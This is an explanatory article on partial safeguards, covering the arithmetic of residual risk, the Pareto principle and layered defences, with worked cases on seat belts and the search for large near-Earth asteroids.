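# Partial safeguards: when they capture most of a safety goal's value, and when they fail

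## What a partial safeguard is and how its value is measured

A partial safeguard is a measure that blocks some of the ways a harm can happen and knowingly leaves others open. A seat belt, for example, holds a passenger in place during a crash but does nothing to prevent the crash. A complete solution is a measure, or a set of measures, that blocks every way the harm can happen. Complete solutions may not exist, and those that do tend to be expensive, so much practical safety work on roads, in power plants and, lately, in artificial intelligence consists of partial safeguards. Some people think a few simple measures deliver most of the benefit of a complete solution at a small part of the cost, while others think such measures leave out the part that matters.

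Each claim is true of some hazards and false of others, and fairly simple arithmetic settles a good deal of which is which.

### Coverage and residual risk

A safeguard's value is usually measured in terms of expected loss, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the ways it can happen. Coverage is the share of cases, accounts, tasks or causes to which a safeguard applies. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after the safeguard is applied. In its *residual risk* entry, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly defines the term as the portion of risk remaining after security measures.

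High coverage does not imply low residual risk. Take a company with ten warehouses that puts sprinklers in nine of them. Coverage is 90%. But the tenth warehouse stores solvents and accounts for half of the company's expected fire losses, and the sprinklers prevent only 80% of the losses where they hang. The company has then removed 40% of its expected loss, and the residual risk is 60%. In general, if cause number i carries an expected loss Lᵢ and the safeguard removes a fraction rᵢ of it, then

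residual risk = (1 − r₁)L₁ + (1 − r₂)L₂ + … + (1 − rₙ)Lₙ

Coverage counts the causes for which r is above zero. It doesn't measure how large each L is or how far each r falls short of 1.

### The 80/20 observation

Arguments for partial safeguards usually start from concentration of risk, the degree to which a few causes account for most of the expected loss. The best-known form of this idea is the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule, that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes.

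The American quality engineer Joseph Juran, who named the Pareto principle, admitted in *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa* (1974) that the name was a mistake, because Pareto's models were about economics and Pareto had never meant them for other fields. Vilfredo Pareto was an Italian economist who studied wealth. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) traces the rule to his plots of the fraction of people whose wealth exceeded a given amount. Juran extended the rule to other fields. As a young engineer in the 1920s, he noticed that a few kinds of defect accounted for most of the defects in a product, and he later saw the same pattern in absenteeism and the causes of car accidents. He learned of Pareto's work from a manager at General Motors, who had found that the company's executive salaries fitted one of Pareto's formulas. When Juran needed a short name for his "vital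 few and trivial many" in a 1951 handbook, he used Pareto's.

So the general rule began as a practical man's observation that many lists are lopsided. How lopsided depends on the distribution. For a power law, in which the frequency of a value x falls off in proportion to x^(−α), *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the share W of the total that belongs to the largest fraction P:

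W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1)), for α above 2

With α = 2.1, roughly the figure for wealth in the United States, the top 20% hold about 86% of the total. With α = 3 they would hold only 45%. By the same formula, the top 20% of websites get about two-thirds of web hits. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that an exact 80/20 split requires an exponent of about 2.16, but accidents and software faults need not have that exponent.

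The physicist Antti Hippeläinen (2026) points out in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* that some split of this kind exists in practically any data. Sort the causes from largest to smallest and let p be the fraction taken so far. As p goes from 0 to 1, the share of the effect those causes produce rises from 0 to 1, while 1 − p falls from 1 to 0. The two must cross somewhere, and at the crossing a fraction p of the causes produces a fraction 1 − p of the effect. Perfectly equal causes give 50/50. For samples of 100 to 100,000 points, Hippeläinen calculates splits from about 29/71 to 20/80 for bell-shaped data and from about 26/74 to 15/85 for exponential data. Power laws fitted to six real datasets gave more extreme splits, down to about 4/96 for the severity of terrorist attacks and 2/98 for word use. A split near 20/80 is therefore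 ordinary and gives no reason to treat 20% as the natural place to stop.

When a hazard is so lopsided that α is 2 or less, the formula for W fails because the distribution has no finite mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the sizes of wars as an example. Any record of past wars has an average, but one more very large war can raise it sharply, so a safeguard that would have prevented 80% of the recorded losses may miss most future losses. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns more broadly against trusting such laws further than the data support, and notes that the belief that Pareto's law was constant once made attempts to change the distribution of wealth look pointless.

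### Five causes of accident

For a partial safeguard to be cheap, a few causes must account for most of the losses, and those causes must also be inexpensive to remove. The 80/20 rule leaves out the second condition. In an invented example that meets both, five causes of accident, A to E, carry expected yearly losses of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4, a total of 100. Removing them costs 1, 3, 6, 20 and 70 a year in the same units, also a total of 100.

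Removing A and B eliminates 80% of the loss for 4% of the cost of removing all five causes. A and B are 40% of the causes, so this is not an 80/20 split. C is still worth removing, since it costs 6 and saves 10. D costs 20 and saves 6, and E is worse. A sensible owner removes A, B and C and accepts the remaining loss of 10 a year.

If the costs were reversed, so that A cost 70 to remove and E cost 1, the risk would be as concentrated as before. But spending 4% of the full cost would remove only D and E, which account for 10% of the loss.

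Go back to the original costs and change what is at stake. Let the same five causes be yearly chances of a disaster from which there is no recovery: 6%, 2%, 1%, 0.6% and 0.4%. Assume that the causes act independently and that the chances stay the same from year to year. To get through a year, the owner has to escape all five:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.994 × 0.996 ≈ 0.903

The chance of getting through fifty years is 0.903⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, so disaster within fifty years is more than 99% likely. With A and B gone, the same calculation runs:

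0.99 × 0.994 × 0.996 ≈ 0.980, and 0.9801⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of disaster within fifty years is still about 63%.

| Causes removed | Total cost | Yearly expected loss removed (first version) | Chance of disaster within 50 years (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 99% |
| A | 1 | 60% | 87% |
| A, B | 4 | 80% | 63% |
| A, B, C | 10 | 90% | 39% |
| A, B, C, D | 30 | 96% | 18% |
| All five | 100 | 100% | 0% |

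In the first version, the losses of different years add up. Each year somebody pays for the damage and starts again, so 80% less loss per year is 80% less over fifty years. In the second version, there is no starting again after a loss, so all fifty years have to go well, and removing one cause helps only if none of the others causes a loss first. The value of each measure therefore depends on which others are in place. Removing E while the other four causes remain raises the chance of lasting fifty years by about a tenth of a percentage point. Removing E after the other four raises it by 18 points, more than the 13 points gained by removing A first.

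A is still the best buy, then B, and so on down the list, but the case for stopping early is weaker. In the first version, a unit of money spent on A does about 1,050 times as much good as a unit spent on E. In the second version, the ratio is about 49 if the safeguards are added in order. E is still a poor bargain, but if the thing at risk is valuable enough, 18 points of survival may well be worth 70 units of money.

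How long the danger lasts also matters. Over a single year, removing A and B cuts the chance of disaster from 9.7% to 2.0%, close to the full four-fifths reduction. Over five years, the chance falls from 40% to about 10%. Most of the benefit disappears only over decades. Removing A and B also increases the average time until disaster from about 10 years to about 50, and someone may use those years to find a cheaper way of removing C, D and E. A partial safeguard against an irrecoverable loss therefore looks much better if the danger is temporary or if work on removing the rest continues.

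### Four relations between effort and value

The two versions of the example differ in how effort turns into safety. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the total of a public good can be the sum of individual contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using a city wall as his illustration. Four relations between effort and safety cover most disputes about partial safeguards.

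In the simplest one, losses add up. The value V of a safeguard is the sum of what it removes from each cause:

V = r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ + … + rₙLₙ

Partial safeguards work best for the first version of each of the five causes, because any progress helps, regardless of what happens elsewhere.

A chain is only as good as its weakest link. If x₁ to xₙ are the strengths of the links, then

V = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

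Varian's wall fits this formula when the enemy can come over at the lowest point. If one stretch is three metres high, raising all the others from five metres to ten achieves nothing. Varian shows that when the people responsible differ in how hard they find effort, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the outcome depends on whoever finds effort hardest. An additive system becomes more reliable with extra people, because it can depend on whoever finds effort easiest. The irrecoverable disaster above is also somewhat like a weakest-link system, since each of the fifty years must pass without disaster.

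Layers behave in nearly the opposite way. When a danger has to get past several safeguards in turn, and each safeguard fails independently with probability f, the chance that all of them fail is

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Three layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, together let through one danger in a thousand. This is the strongest argument for imperfect measures, and it depends heavily on the layers being independent. If a single event also disables all three layers on one occasion in a hundred, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Adding the third layer then cuts the failure rate by a little under half, rather than tenfold. The International Atomic Energy Agency divides the protection of a nuclear plant into five levels, from preventing departures from normal operation to limiting the radiological consequences of an accident.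 The scheme is meant to subject all safety-related activities to independent layers of provisions, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

Finally, there may be a threshold T below which effort x gains little or nothing:

V = 0 if x < T, and V = 1 if x ≥ T

Some safeguards have no value until they reach a threshold, just as four-fifths of a bridge carries nobody across. Effort beyond the threshold adds nothing, so a measure that just reaches it is as good as one that takes much more effort. Real thresholds are often blurred, and a logistic curve, which is smooth and S-shaped, then describes them better than a sudden step.

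Most real systems mix these relations, as Varian says of his three. Still, many disputes over whether a measure is "good enough" seem to be about which formula applies. If a measure fixes four of five equally important weaknesses, someone who adds up the contributions will consider the problem 80% solved, while someone who thinks the system is only as strong as its weakest part will focus on the weakness that remains.

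### Shared failures and dangers that respond

Four more terms describe how a safeguard's value in practice can differ from its value in theory, and the standard way to guard against that difference.

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or condition defeats several safeguards at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of two emergency diesel generators, which may both fail because of the same bad fuel oil.

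An adaptive hazard is a danger that shifts towards whatever the safeguard leaves unprotected, as an attacker does. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defender with a limited budget should concentrate it on the sites where it has the greatest effect when the threat is chance, but should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary.

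Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because a safeguard makes them feel protected. An example would be a driver who drives faster because he is wearing a seat belt, though unlike an attacker, he doesn't intend any harm.

Defence in depth is the use of several imperfect safeguards so that if one fails, another can still work. In nuclear safety, it includes physical barriers and redundant and diverse safety functions, according to the NRC's archived entry *Defense-in-depth*. The commission's risk glossary does not give a single definition because the choice has policy implications.

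The five-cause calculation can fail if the hazard adapts to the safeguard. Suppose that A to E are five doors to the same strongroom, and that 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4% of past thefts came through them respectively. Locking A and B would have stopped 80% of those thefts, but if thieves who find those doors locked use C instead, the locks will stop hardly any future thefts. The past thefts were concentrated because the thieves preferred one door, which had more to do with their convenience than with the building.

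But response does not always favour the attacker. Varian ends with a small model in which the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden to the defender than to the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender need only do enough to deter him. If the ratio runs the other way, the defender must make as much effort as he can while the attacker keeps trying. So even a breakable lock on door C can work if it makes theft more trouble than it is worth, which for an ordinary thief may not take much.

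### Four questions for every case

Eight cases follow, four from engineering and public safety and four from AI. Each faces the same questions.

1. What share of the loss did the safeguard remove, and at what cost? A count of the causes or cases covered does not answer this, as the warehouses show.

2. What was left? The size of the remainder matters, and so does its kind: a residual loss that people can absorb every year is a different thing from a small yearly chance of losing everything.

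3. Did the remaining danger change in response? Attackers may move to the open door, and protected people may grow careless.

4. How could anyone tell? Where accidents are frequent, before-and-after counts can settle the matter, provided that other things have not changed meanwhile. Where the feared event is rare they settle very little. In the disaster example, an owner who has removed A and B has an 82% chance of seeing ten quiet years. An owner who has done nothing at all has a 36% chance of seeing the same.

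## Seat belts and the lives saved by car safety technology

Road accidents are common enough for researchers to measure how well a safeguard works, and they have measured seat belts for decades. A three-point belt crosses the hips and runs diagonally over the chest, and is attached to the car at three places. A body that stops from speed v over a distance d decelerates at an average of v²/2d. If a car hits a wall at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and its front crumples by 0.6 metres, a belted driver therefore slows with the car at about 188 metres per second squared, or 19 times the acceleration of gravity, which people can usually survive. An unbelted driver keeps moving at the original speed until he hits the steering wheel or windscreen, which has almost stopped by then. If his body stops over 5 centimetres, the deceleration is twelve times as large. The belt also keeps the driver inside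 the car and spreads the force over the pelvis, ribs and collarbone, which can withstand more of it than the face or belly.

Crashes have many causes, such as drink, ice, fatigue and bad brakes, but they kill people in cars in only a few ways. The occupants strike the inside of the car, strike one another or are thrown out. A belt guards against these impacts and ejections, so it works whatever caused the crash. It also helps in crashes very different from a head-on collision. In light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans), many of the unbelted occupants who died were in rollovers or were thrown out through a door or window. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, credits belts with over 60% of the light-truck occupants whom safety devices saved in 2012.

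### How NHTSA measured the effect

NHTSA estimates that three-point belts cut the risk of death in the front seats of cars by 45%. In an earlier study for the agency, published in 2000, Kahane estimated a 60% reduction for light trucks.

These figures are hard to obtain because the federal database of fatal crashes leaves out every crash in which nobody died. If a belt saves a driver who was alone in the car, and nobody else dies, the crash isn't in the database, so researchers can't simply divide belted deaths by belted crashes. Double-pair comparison, a method that Leonard Evans of General Motors published in 1986, avoids this problem by using the front passenger as a gauge of how severe the crashes were.

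Take cars that carried a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. In one group only the driver wore a belt, and D₁ drivers and P₁ passengers died. In the other group neither wore one, and D₀ drivers and P₀ passengers died. The belted driver's risk, relative to an unbelted driver's, is then

R = (D₁/P₁) ÷ (D₀/P₀)

If 1,000 drivers and 1,000 passengers died in the cars where neither wore a belt, and 550 drivers and 1,000 passengers died in the cars where only the driver wore one, R is 0.55 and the belt cut the driver's risk of death by 45%. It doesn't matter if belted drivers have gentler crashes on the whole, because gentler crashes would also kill fewer of their unbelted passengers.

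The method does require knowing who wore a belt. Once states began fining people for not wearing one, unbelted survivors had a reason to lie. An unbelted driver who survives and claims he wore a belt moves his dead passenger into the first group, which raises P₁ and makes belts look more effective than they are. Kahane corrected for this in the 2000 study. The later lives-saved study uses police records of belt use among the dead, which NHTSA considers accurate.

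### From a percentage to a count of lives

The people saved by seat belts can't be individually identified, so Kahane infers their number from the belted people who died. If belts cut the risk of death by 45%, then 100 belted deaths imply that 100/0.55, or about 182, people would have died without belts, so belts saved 82. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the effectiveness percentage. At 40%, the same 100 deaths would imply 67 people saved.

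Kahane then repeats the step for each device, removing the newest first. In one of his examples, 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Without the air bags, 510 would have died. Without the belts as well, 879 would have died, and with a rigid 1960 steering column, 1,000. The devices together therefore saved 619 lives, 369 of which are credited to belts. The order of removal changes each device's share but not the total. If belts were counted first and the same percentages held, they would be credited with saving 420 lives, because their percentage would apply to 1,000 deaths instead of 879.

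By this count, vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, or 54%. Energy-absorbing steering assemblies add 79,989, frontal air bags 42,856 and better door locks 42,135. These four of the fourteen groups of devices make up 81% of the total.

The total leaves out the deaths that no device prevented, which makes the support for the 80/20 rule look stronger than it is. Kahane estimates that 49,214 people would have died in cars and light trucks in 2012 with 1960 technology and no belts. The value curve is much flatter when measured against that figure.

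| Device | Occupants saved in 2012 | Running share of the 49,214 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 31% |
| Frontal air bags | 2,930 | 37% |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 2,407 | 42% |
| Side-impact protection and side air bags | 1,512 | 45% |
| Padding and safer instrument panels | 1,350 | 48% |
| Electronic stability control | 1,324 | 51% |
| Better door locks | 1,127 | 53% |
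| Seven others together | 1,383 | 56% |
| Deaths that no device prevented | 21,696 | |

So belts account for over half of the lives saved by all the devices, and a little under a third of the lives a complete solution would have saved. Even that third is somewhat high, because it includes some lives that newer devices helped to save. NHTSA's official figure for 2012 is 12,174 lives saved, compared with what would have happened in the same cars if nobody had buckled up.

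The table may also understate the benefit of the later devices listed at the bottom. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, and only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it in 2012. Crude scaling to the whole fleet gives about 6,500 lives saved a year, more than twice the figure for frontal air bags. A policy of stopping at seat belts because further gains seemed to be shrinking would have missed this benefit.

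According to NHTSA's later report *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. In a separate report on the cost of crashes, NHTSA credits seat belt use with saving 404,000 lives from 1975 to 2019.

### What the lives cost

*Cost Per Life Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2004) estimates that a core group of safety devices, including seat belts, cost buyers about $751,000 per life saved over 1968–2002 and about $544,000 in 2002 alone, in 2002 dollars. At the time, the US Department of Transportation accepted costs of up to $3 million per life saved. Kahane's estimates leave out the injuries the devices prevented and the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, and he meant them as a guide to the order of magnitude.

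Belts alone must have been cheaper. In 1985, before air bags were common, the core group added about $298 to the price of a car. By 1997, when air bags were in general use and automatic belts had come and largely gone, it added about $710. The first $298 paid for the three-point belt, the steering column, the door beams and several other things. Much of the next $412 went on air bags, which saved about a fifth as many people in 2012 as belts did.

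Newer estimates also show benefits well above costs. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cost $1.05 trillion from 1968 to 2019, including fuel, and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. Most of that benefit is the monetary value the paper assigns to length and quality of life. The savings on medical bills, lost work, damage and other economic losses come to $3.7 trillion, about 3.5 times the cost. Dividing the cost by the 860,000 lives saved gives about $1.2 million per life in 2019 dollars. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) estimates that the safety equipment added $2,428 to the cost of the average 2019 car, or 9.2% of the total.

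Simons and colleagues did not estimate what governments and others spent on campaigns to get people to wear seat belts, which is a real cost because belts only work when worn. The estimated number of lives saved each year by all car safety devices rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because states passed belt laws and millions of people began to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

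### Did drivers take back the gain?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that calculations of this kind leave out how drivers respond. People want to arrive quickly as well as safely, and perhaps to enjoy the drive, so they drive faster when a device makes crashes less deadly. Peltzman concluded that this risk compensation, together with the safety that people would have bought without any rules, cancelled almost all the benefit of the federal standards. His time-series data suggested that the standards had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

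If seat belts cut an occupant's risk of death in a crash by 45%, drivers would have to respond by having about 82% more crashes (1/0.55 ≈ 1.82) to bring occupant deaths back to their old level. Pedestrians get no protection from the driver's belt, so their deaths would rise by 82% if crashes with them increased at the same rate. If both kinds of crash rose by only 10%, occupant deaths would still fall by 39.5%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 10%. Deaths outside the car are therefore a good place to look for risk compensation.

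Peltzman also studied the new safety devices early, using data that ended in 1972, when most cars on the road had few of them. Kahane estimates that technology prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths that year. Baby boomers were learning to drive and new interstate highways were opening at the time, and either change could easily hide an effect of that size. But Kahane's estimates can't refute Peltzman by themselves, because he assumes that people would have driven the same way without the devices.

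Alma Cohen and Liran Einav ran a better test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), using data on belt use and road deaths in the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Simply comparing belt use with deaths could make belts look less useful than they are, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore relied on the changes in belt use that came from new laws. States passed these laws in different years, so states that had not yet passed one served as a comparison.

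Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists as belt use increased, and total deaths fell. If Peltzman was right, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should have risen. A small response is still possible, because variation between states could hide a modest change in pedestrian deaths, but a response large enough to cancel the belt's benefit is hard to reconcile with these results.

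### Why the laws saved fewer lives than expected

Cohen and Einav also found that belt use saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA's effectiveness figure implied. Risk compensation could explain the gap, but their test gave it little support. A likelier explanation is that the people who obey a new belt law are not a random sample of drivers, which road-safety researchers call selective recruitment.

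Suppose a law raises belt use from 20% to 70% of drivers, and a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%. A forecaster who treats all drivers alike will expect the law to prevent 22.5% of the deaths that would occur without belts, since half of all drivers start wearing them. But suppose the 30% who still refuse are also the ones who drink and speed, and account for half of those deaths, while the careful 20% who always wore belts account for a tenth. The new wearers then account for 40%, and the law prevents only 18%, even though belts are still 45% effective for each person who wears one.

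The 2012 figures fit this pattern. About 86% of people wore belts. If the other 14% had been typical drivers and passengers, and belts halve the risk of death (a rough average for cars and light trucks), the unbelted would have made up about a quarter of the dead. At the same effectiveness, NHTSA's figure of 12,174 people saved implies that about 12,174 belted people were killed. That leaves about 9,500 unbelted people among the 21,696 dead, or 44%. The 14% without belts therefore had far more than their share of the danger. A forecast that multiplies belt use by effectiveness wrongly treats them as typical. Kahane's accounts largely avoid this error because they start from belted people who died.

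### People outside the car

A belted car occupant still faces 55% of an unbelted occupant's risk of death, and belts don't protect people the car hits. Of the 613,501 people in Kahane's total of lives saved, only 2,936 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, and better brakes and stability control saved them.

NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than the year before, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). More than 7,000 pedestrians die in a typical year, close to a fifth of all road deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation says people outside vehicles have made up a growing share of deaths in recent years. Seat belts reduce deaths only among people inside vehicles, so part of such a rise would occur even if drivers were no more dangerous to pedestrians than before.

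Even so, the seat belt is a good safeguard, because each death it prevents lowers the total regardless of what happens elsewhere on the road. A driver saved by a belt stays alive even if a car hits a pedestrian in the next street. The hazard is also mostly physical, so it does not adapt to the belt. Drivers could adapt by taking more risks, but they seem to have changed their behaviour little. Finally, road deaths are frequent enough for researchers to check such claims using double-pair comparison, which would be impossible for a danger that had not yet killed anyone.

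## The search for large asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre or two wide could kill people in every country, wherever it struck. Astronomers have been searching for such asteroids since the 1990s to give governments time to prevent a collision. The search is a partial safeguard because it began with the largest objects and left most of the smaller ones for later.

Asteroid impacts have caused no significant loss of life in recorded history, according to the US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). Researchers therefore cannot measure the benefit of the search by counting deaths, as they do with seat belts. Instead, they estimate the danger with models that multiply the number of asteroids of each size by the chance that one hits Earth and by the number of people it would kill.

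### Why a few objects account for most of the risk

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), the work of a "science definition team" of asteroid and telescope specialists, sets out such a model in detail. The team considered objects whose orbits come within 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's, and estimated the number N that are wider than D kilometres as

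N = 198 × D^(−2.354)

Each time the width halves, there are about five times as many asteroids and they hit about five times as often, but each impact kills about a quarter as many people. The energy of an impact grows with the cube of the asteroid's width, and the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy, so the devastated area grows with the square of the width. If blast were the only danger, small asteroids would therefore account for slightly more deaths than large ones.

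Above some size, however, an impact could start fires around the world and disrupt the climate enough to ruin harvests. The team assumed that asteroids less than about 1.4 kilometres wide would have no global effect, that one about 1.6 kilometres wide would kill 10% of humanity, and that one ten kilometres wide would kill 90%. The expected yearly death toll is therefore 34 times as high for asteroids about 1.6 kilometres wide as for those about 1.3 kilometres wide.

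Adding up the team's figures by size gives the following totals. The last column is a forecast for 2008, after ten years of searching.

| Width | Objects on close orbits | People affected per year, before the search | People affected per year, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–140 m | about 283,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 140–900 m | about 19,700 | 176 | 158 |
| 0.9–1.4 km | 171 | 14 | 6 |
| Over 1.4 km | 87 | 1,024 | 90 |

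Before the search, 87 of about 300,000 objects accounted for 82% of the expected toll, which is far more concentrated than an 80/20 split. The size at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe is largely a guess, and the team's estimates of the yearly toll from global effects range from 322 to 3,065. But those effects make up 77% of the total in the low case and 86% in the high case, so the concentration doesn't depend much on that threshold.

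"People affected" is an awkward unit. For tsunamis it mostly measures damaged property, because the team expected most people to leave the coast in time and thought that perhaps a tenth of those affected would die.

The largest asteroids are also the easiest to find. Asteroids shine by reflecting sunlight, and the amount they reflect depends on their surface area. At the same distance, an asteroid one kilometre wide is about 51 times as bright as an equally dark one 140 metres wide, so a modest telescope can detect it from much farther away. By the team's formula, there are also only about a hundredth as many of the larger asteroids.

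### The Spaceguard goal

In the early 1990s the US Congress asked NASA how to find near-Earth asteroids faster. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992) proposed an international network of telescopes that would raise the discovery rate from a few asteroids a month to as many as a thousand. A nearly complete census of the large ones would then take about 25 years instead of several centuries. *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* describes the network as six telescopes with mirrors two to three metres across. Morrison, the NASA scientist who had presented the proposal to Congress, recalled in his testimony *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that hardly anyone outside the responsible committee supported it at the time.

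NASA began its part of the search in 1998, aiming to find over 90% of near-Earth objects wider than one kilometre by the end of 2008, a target known as the Spaceguard goal. LINEAR, the most productive early search, used a telescope with a mirror only one metre across. By 2010, the National Research Council estimated that astronomers had found nearly 85% of about 940 such objects, and in 2011 NASA announced that the share had passed 90%.

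One way to estimate the share of large asteroids that have been found, without knowing the total, is to count how often telescopes detect ones already in the catalogue. If a survey detects 100 large asteroids and 85 of them are already catalogued, the catalogue is about 85% complete. This method somewhat overestimates completeness, because asteroids on orbits that are hard to observe tend to be missing from both the catalogue and the survey.

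### The risk removed per dollar

According to the 2003 figures, the first search would cut the expected toll from about 1,250 people a year to about 290. If only a tenth of the tsunami victims are counted as deaths, it would cut deaths from about 1,090 a year to about 155. The National Research Council later calculated a drop from more than 1,000 a year to 91, partly because newer estimates had lowered the number of mid-sized asteroids and the harm from tsunamis.

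The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the search, according to the National Research Council. Ten years at that rate comes to $40 million, a rough figure that is probably too low because the US Air Force also helped pay for LINEAR.

As the next step, NASA's 2003 team recommended finding 90% of the objects wider than 140 metres that pass close to Earth. The team expected this to remove 90% of the risk from asteroids less than one kilometre wide and nearly all the remaining risk from larger ones.

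| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Objects sought | over 1 km | over 140 m |
| People affected per year | about 1,250 → 290 | about 300 → under 30 |
| Cost | about $40 million | $236–397 million |
| Yearly toll removed per $1 million | about 24 | about 0.7–1.1 |

A dollar spent on the first search therefore removed roughly 20 to 35 times as much risk as a dollar spent on the second would. Even if the first search cost twice as much as estimated, the ratio would be at least ten.

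The second search still looks worth doing. The team valued the prevention of one death at $1.6 million as a world average, and found that nearly every system it considered would repay its cost within a year of starting work. That finding is probably too favourable, because about half of the 91 yearly deaths in the 2010 estimate came from large asteroids that the first search hadn't yet found. If we credit the second search only with removing 90% of the other half, it prevents about 41 expected deaths a year, worth $65 million, and repays its cost in roughly four to six years. A catalogue stays useful for much longer than that. The second search is like cause C in the invented example of five causes, which was much less worthwhile to remove than A but still worth removing.

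The case may have weakened further since then. The 2003 formula for all near-Earth asteroids implies about 96,000 wider than 140 metres, but scientists now estimate about 25,000, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. If the lower estimate is right, the impacts the second search is meant to prevent are rarer than the team assumed.

### What finding an asteroid achieves

Finding an asteroid doesn't change its path. The National Research Council compares the search to looking both ways before crossing a street, which has no effect on the traffic. The estimate of 1,000 expected deaths a year reflected ignorance, because any undiscovered asteroid might have been on its way to Earth. When astronomers find one and calculate that its orbit is safe for the next century, they can stop counting it toward the expected deaths.

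Nearly all of them were safe all along. On the 2003 figures, the chance that an asteroid wider than 1.4 kilometres would hit Earth within a century was about 1 in 14,000. So the search was always very likely to find nothing that needed stopping. It could save lives only in the one case in 14,000, and then only if somebody could push the asteroid off course. Suppose that astronomers find a share C of the dangerous asteroids in time, and that engineers can deflect a share d of those. If L is the expected loss without any search, then the loss to expect when the search begins is

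(1 − C × d) × L

If C is 90% and d is 50%, 55% of the loss remains. The 2003 calculation in effect sets d at 100%, because the team assumed that people would have years or decades to act once an asteroid was catalogued. NASA's DART spacecraft shifted the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres wide in 2022, but an asteroid one kilometre wide has about 240 times the mass. Deflection may also have to begin before astronomers are certain of a collision, as the National Research Council points out, and a government might wait too long.

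This weakness hardly matters at present for the large asteroids already catalogued, because none of them has a significant chance of hitting Earth within the next century and so none needs to be deflected. It would matter if an undiscovered one turned out to be dangerous.

### What the catalogue misses

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and most last came near it long before anyone could record their orbits. Astronomers usually don't discover them until they are inside Jupiter's orbit, about nine months' travel from Earth's orbit. NASA's team attributed about 10 deaths a year to them, around 1% of the original danger, and advised against spending a limited budget on them.

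Comets' share of the danger grows as searches reduce the danger from asteroids. If the second search succeeded, asteroids would account for only about 7 expected deaths a year on the 2003 figures, again counting a tenth of the tsunami victims. Comets would then make up more than half of the danger. The team also wrote that long-period comets might cause most of the impacts large enough for mass extinction, although it estimated that comets wider than 4.5 kilometres hit Earth only once in about 1.3 billion years, compared with once in about 21 million years for asteroids of that size.

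Some asteroids are too small for either search. The one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 metres wide and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. It came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody saw it approaching. Another asteroid, 2024 YR4, is about 60 metres wide, and astronomers discovered it in December 2024, just after it passed Earth. Early in 2025 they estimated that it had about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but further observations ruled that out.

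A search for objects over 140 metres would also find about half of those over 50 metres. But in a simulation that the National Research Council describes, more than 10% of the objects over 50 metres that were due to hit Earth within fifty years struck before anyone discovered them. Many of the others gave only weeks or months of warning, which is enough time to evacuate a city but not to deflect an asteroid.

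The second search is far behind schedule. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90% of the potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. In 2010 the National Research Council judged that the funding was too low to find even most of the objects that might threaten people. Astronomers have still found fewer than half of the 25,000 or so asteroids of that size, according to Universe Today.

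NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the others. It will detect asteroids' heat, so it can find dark ones that reflect little light, and its sunshade will let it look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. It will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi*, and the survey will last at least five years. The telescope will therefore still be surveying in late 2032, almost twelve years after the deadline.

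### Why the first search did so much

The first search achieved so much for the effort largely because wider asteroids are both deadlier and brighter. If small asteroids had been easier to see, astronomers might have started with the 283,000 objects between 45 and 140 metres wide. Finding all of them would have removed about 3% of the expected toll.

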